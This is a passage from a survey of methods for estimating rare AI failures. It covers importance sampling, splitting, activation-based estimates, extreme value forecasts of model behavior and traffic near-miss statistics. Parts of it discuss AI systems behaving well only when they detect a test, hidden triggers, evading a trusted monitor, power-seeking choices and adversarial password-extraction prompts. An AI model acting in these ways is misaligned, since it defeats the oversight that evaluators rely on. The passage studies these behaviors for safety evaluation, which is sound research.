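Estimating an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% by counting takes about a million answers to a single query. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing samples where failures are common and reweighting them to recover their true frequency. Angell and colleagues use it as follows:

1. The evaluator samples answers from a version of the model that fails much more often than the original.
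2. For each answer x, the evaluator calculates p(x), the probability that the original model would give exactly this answer, and q(x), the same probability for the failure-prone version.
3. A harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x) failures, and a harmless answer counts as 0.
4. The average over all samples is the estimated elicitation probability of the original model.

Suppose only one possible answer is harmful. The original model gives it with probability 1 in 10,000 and the failure-prone version with probability 50%. Each harmful sample from the failure-prone version then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If 250 of 500 samples from that version are harmful, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.0002, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. Drawing 500 samples from the original model instead would give a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

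The estimate is unbiased (correct on average over many repetitions) if the failure-prone version can produce every harmful answer the original can. But a single estimate may be badly wrong. Suppose the original model has two possible harmful answers, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The failure-prone version gives the first one half the time and the second only once in a million. In almost every set of 500 samples, the second answer is missing and the estimate is about 1 in 20,000, half the true value. An evaluator would see hundreds of failures in such a set and no sign of a problem. About once in 2,000 sets, the second answer does appear, with a weight of 50, and the estimate jumps to about 10%.

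The best failure-prone version would give only harmful answers, in the same relative proportions as the original model. One sample would then be enough, because every weight would equal the elicitation probability. Building such a version would require already knowing that probability, so researchers look for one that comes close.

Angell and colleagues report that their method matches the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also tested questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts, and the method saved more samples when the model did so more rarely.

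Their main comparison is between 1,000 reweighted samples and 10,000 ordinary ones, and it leaves out every request for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. It therefore provides little evidence about elicitation probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are much smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion, but they have no independent check on these. Even the estimates from ordinary samples are imprecise. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

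They also used another model to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each while keeping the meaning. For one request, Phi-4's estimated elicitation probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A 20-fold reduction in samples is modest compared with that difference, so the samples it frees up are probably best used to test more wordings rather than to measure each one more precisely.

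### Multilevel splitting

An evaluator who has no failure-prone version can approach a rare failure in stages. This method, multilevel splitting, needs a risk score, a continuous measure of how close a system comes to failure on one input, defined even when it does not fail. For a simulated car, the score could be based on the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian during a drive, with smaller gaps meaning higher risk. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

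1. Simulate 1,000 drives and rank them by their smallest gap.
2. Keep the 100 drives with the smallest gaps and discard the rest. The largest gap among the 100 becomes the first threshold, and the share kept, 10%, becomes the first factor.
3. Copy the remaining drives until there are 1,000 again, and make small random changes to each copy, for example to where the pedestrian starts walking. Undo any change that takes the gap back above the threshold. Accept the others at rates that keep realistic situations as common as they should be.
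4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with smaller and smaller thresholds until at least a tenth of the drives end in a collision. Multiply all the factors, including the final share of collisions.

If the probability of a collision is one in a million, splitting takes about six rounds, each of which multiplies the estimate by a factor of about 10%. In the ideal case, the standard error is about 23% of the estimate. Counting collisions directly would take more than 18 million drives to reach the same precision. Splitting would take about 100,000 drives in total if the evaluator made 20 changes to each copy so that the copies differed enough from one another.

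The method depends on the risk score rising as the system gets closer to failure. Suppose the car's software also crashes when it sees a particular combination of road signs. The gap to the nearest pedestrian doesn't indicate how close the software is to this crash, so the evaluator may never find that combination, however many rounds the procedure runs. The estimate would then cover only one of the two ways to fail. Splitting continues until it reaches actual failures, unlike extrapolation from high risk scores, which the next section discusses.

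Splitting is difficult to apply to text because text has no small changes comparable to moving a pedestrian by a few centimeters. Replacing one word can change a model's answer completely. Researchers have therefore applied splitting to the numbers inside a language model instead of its input text.

### Estimating failures from activations

The Alignment Research Center argues that some failures may be so rare, or so well hidden, that nobody can find an example. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) mentions a model that behaves catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody can currently calculate these factors, so searching possible inputs would not find the failure, but the model could still receive them one day.

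The Center's alternative is to estimate the probability from the network's internal structure. Suppose analysis shows that a failure requires three independent internal conditions at once, each of which occurs once in a million inputs. About 3 million samples are enough for a rough estimate of the three rates, and multiplying them gives a failure probability of 10^-18. Finding one such failure by random sampling would take about 10^18 samples.

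The estimate is accurate only if the three conditions are independent. If a common cause with a probability of one in a billion triggers all three, it raises each individual rate by only 0.1%, which no realistic test would detect. But it also raises the true failure probability to about one in a billion, a billion times the estimate. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to multiplying the failure rates of separate programs. The Center responds that the analysis must use the structure of the network to show that the conditions are independent, which is much harder than assuming it.

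*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is the starting point for this work on language models. Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on three small models with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a random string of tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes, and outputs the token with the highest score. A "failure" occurs when the model outputs one particular token. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs to obtain reference probabilities and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

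Two of the methods use importance sampling, generating inputs that make the target token more likely and then reweighting the results. Two others use activations. The simpler one measures how far the target token's score falls short of the highest score and fits a normal distribution to these shortfalls.

The other activation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the final activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part from every input with the second part from every other, turning 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is that large in one of every 10,000 inputs. The real samples would contain about 6.6 large values of each part but probably no input with both. The artificial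 samples would contain about 43 combinations with both, giving an estimate of 1 in 100 million.

The importance sampling methods did best, followed by QLD. Fitting a normal distribution was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods that use activations because importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that make the model fail. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose output looks random. Finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

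Activation-based estimates might also improve training, since developers could adjust a model to lower its estimated failure probability. Doing this with importance sampling is essentially adversarial training, because both rely on finding inputs that cause failures. But training against an activation-based estimate could reduce failures that nobody has found.

### How to score an estimate

To compare such methods, researchers need a rule for scoring how bad each error is. Suppose the true probability is one in a million. The table gives the scores of three wrong estimates under three rules, where lower is better.

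| Estimate | Squared error | Squared error of the logarithm | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^-12 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.81 × 10^-12 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 81 × 10^-12 | 5.3 | 1.4 |

Ordinary squared error is unsuitable because it penalizes a tenfold overestimate more than an estimate of zero. The squared error of the logarithm penalizes tenfold errors in either direction equally. Wu and Hilton mainly used the Itakura–Saito loss, which is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1 for a true probability p and an estimate q. It penalizes a tenfold underestimate almost five times as much as a tenfold overestimate.

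The Itakura–Saito loss is also a proper scoring rule, so an evaluator who is unsure of the true probability gets the best expected score by reporting its expected value. Suppose the evaluator thinks the failure probability is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million. The expected value is about 1 in 20,000, which is also the right number for predicting failures in use. Under the logarithmic rule, the best report would be 1 in 1 million, which would understate the expected number of failures 50-fold.

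Wu and Hilton's methods often produced estimates of zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an evaluator would not have those probabilities in real use. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero:

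loss = the integral from p to q of (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small number ε keeps the loss finite. The parameter α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. When ε is negligible, a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate give the same loss at α = 1.5, and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

When they average this loss over many tokens, they weight it so that the same relative error counts about equally for common and rare events. The weights depend on the true probability, so the weighting can change the best answer for an evaluator who is unsure of that probability. In the example above, the best answer at α = 1.5 is again one in a million. At α = 2 the weights are all equal, and the best answer is the expected value.

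Parulekar and Liu also developed a new estimator, which applies multilevel splitting to activations:

1. They record the model's final activations on random inputs and fit a heavy-tailed distribution to them.
2. As the risk score, they use the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The model outputs the target token when this difference is above zero.
3. They sample activations from the fitted distribution and run multilevel splitting until the difference reaches zero.

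The heavy tail matters. When they fitted a normal distribution instead, the loss was typically about five times as high in their tuning experiments.

On Wu and Hilton's test problems, the best method depended on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, splitting beat QLD for all three model sizes. At α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, because its two parts are uncorrelated but not independent. This bias improves its score under a rule that mainly penalizes underestimates. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, a weakness that Wu and Hilton's adjustment had partly hidden.

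Overestimating the probability of a catastrophic failure is usually safer than underestimating it, which favors QLD. But a consistent tenfold overestimate would block systems that are safe enough to use, and an evaluator cannot correct for the bias without knowing its size.

The reference probabilities are uncertain. If a failure has a probability of one in a billion, a sample of 4.3 billion inputs will contain about four failures, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu's method can also reach activations that no actual text would produce, and in some cases it badly underestimated the probability because the fitted distribution had the wrong tail. They therefore treat the method's estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a safety guarantee.

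### From random networks to trained ones

In 2024, the Alignment Research Center reported that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling. In 2025, it adopted a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for any network, an estimate based on the network's structure can be at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. The estimate may use an explanation of that structure, which can be about as long as the network and need not make sense to a human.

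*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights without running them on any input. The method starts with the cumulants of the input distribution, which are numbers that summarize it, and calculates how each layer changes them. The first cumulants are the averages, the second describe how values vary together, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. Tracking more cumulants gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

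For networks of a fixed depth and sufficiently small target errors, the method provably requires less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling about 1,000-fold with two hidden layers and 10- to 100-fold with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at the highest accuracy setting.

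They also estimated the probability that an output crosses a threshold. Sampling N inputs is less accurate than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/N. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their method had an error below 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. Sampling would need roughly 6 million inputs for the same precision. But in practice their method often takes longer than sampling, because the researchers have not optimized it for real hardware.

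The method works only for networks with random weights, which do nothing useful. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that a few of the higher cumulants the method ignores may become important in a trained network. The Center hopes to update a guide to these cumulants after each training step. In 2026, it also published *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, which covers random logical formulas and similar problems. That year it also opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

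A simple example shows how estimating layer by layer can go wrong. The first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the second computes it again and checks whether the two results agree. They always agree, but an estimator that cannot trace the calculation treats them as independent coin tosses and gives a 50% chance of agreement.

Any method is also limited because, as the Center notes, accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least NP-hard, even if the program runs quickly. For example, a model could misbehave only on inputs that solve a long logical puzzle. If the puzzle has 100 random conditions, and a random input meets each with probability 7/8, the average probability of solving such a puzzle is (7/8)^100, or about 1 in 630,000. This is a reasonable estimate even when nobody can tell whether this particular puzzle has a solution.

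If training selected the puzzle to have many solutions, the estimate could be far too low. The Center replies that the training process must have contained the information needed to make this selection, so an estimator that follows the training could use it too, ideally with no more computation than the training itself. Whether this works for real models is an open question. The answer is central to the Center's plan, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), to train models until their estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small.

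### When the assumptions fail

All of these methods need a way to recognize a failure. Suppose a system fails once in a million uses and the detector wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 10,000. The estimated failure rate is then about 100 times too high, and a second system that fails ten times as often gets almost the same estimate, 1.1 in 10,000 instead of 1.01. More samples would reduce the random error in these estimates but not the bias from false positives.

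Estimates can still be useful for comparing systems if the detector misses failures at random. A detector that catches 1% of failures makes every estimate 100 times too low, but a system that fails 1,000 times as often still gets an estimate 1,000 times as high. The Alignment Research Center is more concerned about failures that the detector cannot catch. It suggests using a weaker but trusted AI system as the detector, giving it more time to think and letting it question the stronger system. A sufficiently capable system might still know which harmful actions the detector would miss. The Center acknowledged in 2025 that it had not solved this problem.

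The evaluator also needs to know which inputs the system will receive. Wu and Hilton, as well as Parulekar and Liu, used random strings of independent tokens, whereas the tokens in real prompts depend on one another. If dangerous requests make up 1 in a million test inputs but 1 in 10,000 inputs after release, the failure rate can be 100 times higher than the estimate, even if the estimate was accurate for the test inputs.

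As a partial solution, the Center suggests estimating how likely a team of testers is to find a failure. The team's way of generating inputs defines a probability distribution over inputs, so an evaluator could estimate this likelihood even if the team has never found a failure. The estimate would provide evidence about attackers who use similar methods, but not about those who think of new ones.

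A third assumption is that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A system with harmful aims might behave well whenever it detects a test. The Center argues that such a system would probably mistake a test for real use occasionally, perhaps once in a billion tests. A harmless system would almost never take a catastrophic action by accident, so even a rough estimate could distinguish the two systems if the method could detect such low probabilities. The method would fail if the harmful system waited for a signal that the testers could not produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

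A system could also escape detection without recognizing that it is being tested. Suppose it takes a harmful action at random once in a billion tasks. It would have only a 1% chance of doing so even once in 10 million tests, but would take about ten harmful actions in 10 billion tasks after release. Ruling out such a rate by counting failures would take about 3 billion trials without a harmful action.

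## Scoring near misses and forecasting catastrophes from them

A test without a failure can still show how close the system came to one. If an evaluator gives every test input a risk score, a thousand tests without a failure yield a thousand measurements instead of just a count of zero failures. The highest scores may indicate how bad the worst of a million inputs would be. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting work by producing failures, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prefer to extrapolate from near misses because deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous even in a test.

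### From a near miss to a number

Traffic engineers have scored near misses since at least the 1970s. One score, the time to collision, is how long it would take two road users to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car 20 meters from a stopped truck and moving toward it at 10 meters per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Another score, the post-encroachment time, is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a car drives over a point that a pedestrian left 0.8 seconds earlier, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Both scores fall to zero in a collision, which puts near misses and crashes on the same scale.

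Neither score measures how much harm the collision would have done, so a one-second near miss with a bicycle scores the same as one with a loaded truck. Time to collision also does not count near misses between road users who are not quite on course to collide. For example, it is infinite for two cars that pass in opposite directions a centimeter apart.

For an image classifier, a comparable score is the distance from an input to the nearest input that makes the classifier fail. A successful attack gives an upper bound on this distance, and a robustness certificate gives a lower bound. For a language model, the evaluator can use each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces a harmful answer. Two refusals may read the same even though one query had a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer and the other had a one-in-a-billion chance.

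### Regret in hindsight

Robots that work around people have to predict what those people will do, and many of their prediction errors are harmless. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, use regret to find the errors that matter. Regret is calculated after a drive, when the evaluator knows what everyone else on the road did. It is the reward of the best action the car could have taken, minus the reward of the action it took. Bajcsy's lecture slides, *System-Level Anomalies*, compare two prediction errors of the same size. Regret is high for the error that kept the robot from slowing down when it should have, and low for the error that made no difference to how the robot acted.

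Rewards are hard to compare across situations. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations, a car predicts that a stopped truck will move off, starts to change lanes and collides. In another, the car swerves sharply at an intersection to avoid traffic. The regret is 11.4 for the collision and 11.7 for the swerve, so the collision looks slightly less serious. The researchers therefore convert rewards into probabilities, making each action's probability proportional to e^reward. They then subtract the probability of the chosen action from that of the best one. The best action gets a high probability only if few others are nearly as good. On this 0-to-1 scale, the collision scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

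Across 96 simulated drives of 20 seconds each, the 20 worst by regret and the 20 worst by prediction error overlapped by only 35%. In one drive with a high prediction error, most of the error came from a distant vehicle that had no effect on the car. Converting rewards to probabilities made less difference, since regret with and without the conversion agreed on 95% of the drives.

High-regret drives also made good training data. Retraining the predictor on 20 of them reduced collision cost by 65%, compared with 33% for 20 random drives and 89% for all 76 available drives. These figures are rough because they come from only three held-out high-regret drives.

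Regret in hindsight has a serious gap as a score for near misses, because it judges an action by what happened to follow. Suppose a car fails to notice a red light and crosses an empty intersection. With nobody there, driving on may have been the best action, in which case regret is zero unless the reward function penalizes traffic violations. Nakamura and colleagues' metric gave a score of 0.053 to a real robot that mispredicted a pedestrian but still reached its goal, and 0.307 when a similar error brought the two dangerously close. They intended this, because they wanted to find errors that had degraded the robot's performance. To catch lucky escapes, an evaluator would also have to ask what would have happened in other circumstances, such as if someone had been crossing the intersection. The metric also uses the robot's own reward function, so it cannot reveal that the designer gave collisions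 too little weight.

### Extreme value theory

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that counting encounters below some threshold identifies near misses but does not show how likely a crash is. Researchers usually estimate that likelihood with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate, from a few decades of records, the height of a flood that occurs once in 1,000 years.

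The theory rests on a result similar to the one that makes averages approximately normal. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approximately follows one of three patterns. It has a hard upper limit, thins out roughly exponentially (the Gumbel pattern), or thins out more slowly, like a power of the value. An analyst can therefore fit a simple curve to the highest observed values and extend it beyond them without knowing the rest of the distribution.

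There are two common ways to select the extremes. The block maxima method keeps the worst value from each block of time, such as one cycle of a traffic light. The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every value beyond a threshold. For a high enough threshold, the chance that such a value exceeds it by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξ × y / σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far values typically exceed the threshold, and the shape ξ determines how the tail behaves. The tail has an upper limit when ξ is negative and follows a power law when ξ is positive. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

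Suppose a camera records 100 encounters a day with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. A crash means going 1.5 seconds beyond this threshold. With σ = 0.15 seconds, the forecast depends on the shape as follows:

| Shape ξ | Chance that an encounter is a crash | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 3,300 | 11 |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 1.7 |
| −0.05 | 1 in 1 million | 0.03 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

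The four curves are hard to tell apart in the range the data cover. On an average day, the first three predict about six, five and four encounters below 1.05 seconds. After four days and 400 encounters, the standard error of ξ is still about 0.05, so the data are compatible both with several crashes a year and with practically none.

### Crash forecasts and police records

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) compares such forecasts with police records for five intersections in Leeds. The researchers simulated the traffic so that engineers could also use the method for roads not yet built. The simulated drivers followed a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries. The researchers simulated five hours per intersection, applied the peaks-over-threshold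 method to the times to collision and scaled the result up to a year.

Fitting each hour separately and averaging the five forecasts gave a result within the 95% confidence interval of the true crash rate at all five intersections. Pooling the five hours before fitting gave a result within the interval at three. A standard rule-based traffic model that had not been adjusted to the intersections gave forecasts of zero or statistically invalid results.

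The test was easy to pass because the five intersections had only 17 recorded crashes in three years, which makes the confidence intervals very wide. At the intersection with a single crash, any forecast from about one crash a century to almost two a year would have counted as correct. A forecast of 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would have fallen within all five intervals. The study shows that near misses from the learned model led to forecasts of roughly the right size, but not that the method can distinguish dangerous intersections from safe ones.

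*A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (2024) finds that when analysts use only one near-miss score, the accuracy of both block maxima and peaks over threshold depends on which score they choose.

### Forecasting a language model's worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply extreme value theory to language models. Their question is how high the highest elicitation probability will be among the n queries of a deployment, when the evaluator can test only m. The method has five steps:

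1. Draw m queries, say 1,000, from the same distribution as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. Calculate or estimate each query's elicitation probability p and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises without limit as p approaches 1.
3. Rank the scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores stands for about 1 query in 1,000, and the tenth highest for about 1 in 100.
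4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of their rarity on the other axis.
5. Extend the line to a rarity of 1 in n and convert the score there back into a probability.

The line is straight if the scores follow the Gumbel pattern. Each tenfold increase in queries then divides the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose this factor is 2 and the highest probability among 1,000 queries is one in a million, or 10^−6. The forecast is 10^−3 for 10,000 queries, about 3% for 100,000 and about 18% for a million. A model that looks safe in testing could therefore, once enough people use it, receive a query that often elicits the unwanted behavior.

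The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most tests, the behavior was one fixed sentence containing harmful information, because a single run of the model is enough to calculate its probability. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which lets ordinary queries determine the shape of the tail.

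| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability: average error | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 orders of magnitude |
| Highest elicitation probability: share of underestimates | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a threshold: average error | 0.76 to 0.84 orders of magnitude | 3.31 to 4.04 orders of magnitude |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries: average error | 1.3 orders of magnitude | 2.5 orders of magnitude |

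An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of 10. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000.

Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the line is somewhat cautious, unlike the baseline. About one in three of the line's forecasts still made the model look safer than it was.

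A fixed sentence is a poor proxy for harmful help because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword specific to the substance. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and correctly predicted whether it would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

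The method also worked for behavior that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions developers use to adapt a model to a task, and tested whether any of them led Claude to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. On questions where no prompt in the evaluation set had made the bad choice more likely than not, the method's average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. The models' multiple-choice answers may not reflect what they would do in open-ended tasks.

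Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running them all. They also kept the evaluation and deployment distributions the same, whereas attackers adapt their queries to the model.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance sampling estimates, which cover any answer a judge model considers harmful. They used 30% of their reworded requests for evaluation and treated the rest as deployment queries. They used the share of evaluation queries whose elicitation probability exceeded a given threshold to forecast the chance that at least one of n unseen queries would exceed it. The forecasts closely matched the results on the unseen queries.

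This is a much easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The unseen set was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, so the forecasts required little extrapolation. A random split of the rewordings would also put some version of nearly every original request in both sets, so the result is stronger evidence about new wordings than about new requests.

### Where the forecast error comes from

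Schwarzer and Niekum analyze the line method mathematically. They split its error at the highest deployment score into three main parts.

The noise comes from the random choice of evaluation queries. Its distribution is the same for every model, except that it scales with how steeply the model's scores rise as queries become rarer. With ten points and the usual estimates of rarity, noise makes the forecast too high on average. The usual estimates give the highest of 1,000 scores a rarity of about 1 in 1,000, but on a logarithmic scale the score is rarer than that on average, which makes the line too steep.

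Extrapolating the tail with a straight line gives a wrong forecast if the tail curves. The line overestimates the risk when scores rise more and more slowly as queries become rarer, and underestimates it when they rise faster and faster.

The last part arises when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks. Suppose one prompt in 100 million gets past a chat model's safeguards by a trick that ordinary prompts don't use. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting method can solve this if the ordinary prompts carry little information about the unusual ones.

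A test of the forecast used real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The risk score was based on the probability that the model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example with 250 evaluation prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

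A developer cannot fix this by multiplying every forecast by a safety factor, because some forecasts are already too high. A separate analysis applied a similar score to the smallest Qwen3 model. On average, its forecasts for 10,000 deployment prompts, made from 1,000 evaluation prompts, were too low, while those for 250,000, made from 25,000, were too high. The researchers suspect that the scores level off near a maximum while the line continues upward, but their checks could not confirm this.

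### Training a model to fail predictably

The shape of the tail is a property of the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. They then use the evaluation set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast. Another term in the loss preserves the model's ordinary behavior.

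One test used a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. Most prompts used standard tricks to extract it, but 0.32% contained text that an algorithm had optimized against the model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which made a typical error roughly eight times smaller. Simply training the model to lower its risk scores and statistically correcting the forecasts each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

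The other test was a grid in which an agent must reach a goal, and about 0.15% of layouts contain many traps. Here the risk score is the agent's expected regret on a layout. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from ordinary training for a higher reward. With a statistical correction added to both, the factor was 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training.

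Because a developer might object that earlier evaluations did not cover the trained model, Schwarzer and Niekum also tested a version that limits how far each score can move. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, but the forecast still got worse on 7 of 40 WildChat test sets.

Large tests are still necessary because training requires risk scores for sets as large as the simulated deployment. The method is most useful when a developer will later need many forecasts from small samples.

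### A forecastable tail can be a dangerous one

If a model has a 90% probability of revealing the password on every prompt, a forecast based on a few prompts will be perfect. An accurate forecast shows how high the worst score will be, but the developer still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

Training for accuracy alone can therefore make a model worse. One way to correct a forecast that is too low is to make ordinary prompts riskier, which raises the forecast to match the worst cases. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method avoids this by blocking the parts of each update that would raise a risk score. When they removed this safeguard in the password game and kept the same split throughout, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. With the safeguard, that probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

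Lower risk does not guarantee a better forecast either. If safety training reduces all scores by the same proportion, the curve keeps its shape, and a forecast that missed the rare cases before may still miss them.

A model can also improve its score without becoming safer. The password score covers only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to reveal the password a few words later. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from larger versions of the model. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them, including 170 where it did so only after the first token, and the trained model never revealed it. In the first attempts on WildChat, the constraint on the model's behavior applied at the wrong point in the reply, and the models stopped giving normal answers.

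### Near misses with the wrong causes

Forecasting catastrophes from near misses assumes that both have the same causes. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) makes this assumption explicit by treating traffic conflicts as extreme events at different levels of risk, with collisions as the most extreme. The assumption is plausible when a near miss comes from late braking, since braking half a second later would have caused a crash. It is less plausible for a crash caused by a driver's heart attack, because there may have been no close calls beforehand.

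In the Leeds simulations, the learned driver model sometimes crashed, so Liu and colleagues also estimated crash rates by counting its crashes directly. These estimates ranged from 0 to 47,304 crashes a year. The highest came from 27 crashes in five simulated hours at an intersection where police recorded eight in three years. Near misses from the same simulations gave a forecast of two to four crashes a year there, close to the recorded rate of 2.7.

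Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contain many near misses and hardly any crashes. The model could learn from people how near misses begin and end, but not how crashes happen, so its crashes presumably came from its own flaws. If the model had been driving real cars, an analyst who extrapolated from its realistic near misses would have expected a few crashes a year and missed the actual danger. The same could happen with any AI system that imitates people well in common situations but behaves strangely in rare ones.

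A near-miss score can also leave out a type of accident. If the score measures only distances between vehicles, it contains no information about a car that leaves the road and hits a barrier. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* describes work by Anis and colleagues that adds near misses between vehicles and roadside structures to accident forecasts.

Where close calls are routine, counting them does little to identify which moments are dangerous. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) studies nine intersections in Dhaka, where pedestrians often cross through small gaps in moving traffic. At one of them, two hours of video contained 29,744 encounters with a post-encroachment time below 5 seconds. Police recorded four daytime pedestrian crashes there in five years. The standard method gave a high crash risk for most traffic-light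 cycles, so the paper subtracts the usual level of risk and keeps only the cycles that clearly exceed it. This helps find unusual moments, but a place that was equally dangerous all the time would look safe.

Tests on realistic inputs can still miss the worst case in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that evaluation and deployment inputs can be almost identical by two standard measures of overall difference while their worst cases are arbitrarily far apart. In their construction, a deployment of N inputs contains on average only two of a new, much riskier kind. When N is large, these inputs hardly change the overall distribution, but they determine the highest risk score.

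An evaluator can partly check the assumption by sorting known failures by cause and looking for near misses with each cause, but there are no past cases to sort for failures that would end a civilization. If safety measures make near misses rarer, serious failures should become rarer too. Wei and Heim cite a 1999 paper by Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke as evidence that reducing near misses can have this effect.

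### What incident reports can add

Reports from people who use or operate a system could reveal near misses that no evaluator thought to test for. They are poor data for estimating a rate, because the number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = number of uses × near misses per use × share of near misses that people report

Suppose a developer receives 50 reports in one quarter and 200 in the next. If use of the system doubled and a new reporting button doubled the share of near misses that users report, the rate of near misses per use has not changed and the system is as dangerous as before. Nobody can calculate that rate from the number of reports without knowing both the amount of use and the share of near misses reported. The estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm events does not help, since it comes from healthcare and concerns near misses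 that occurred, not those reported.

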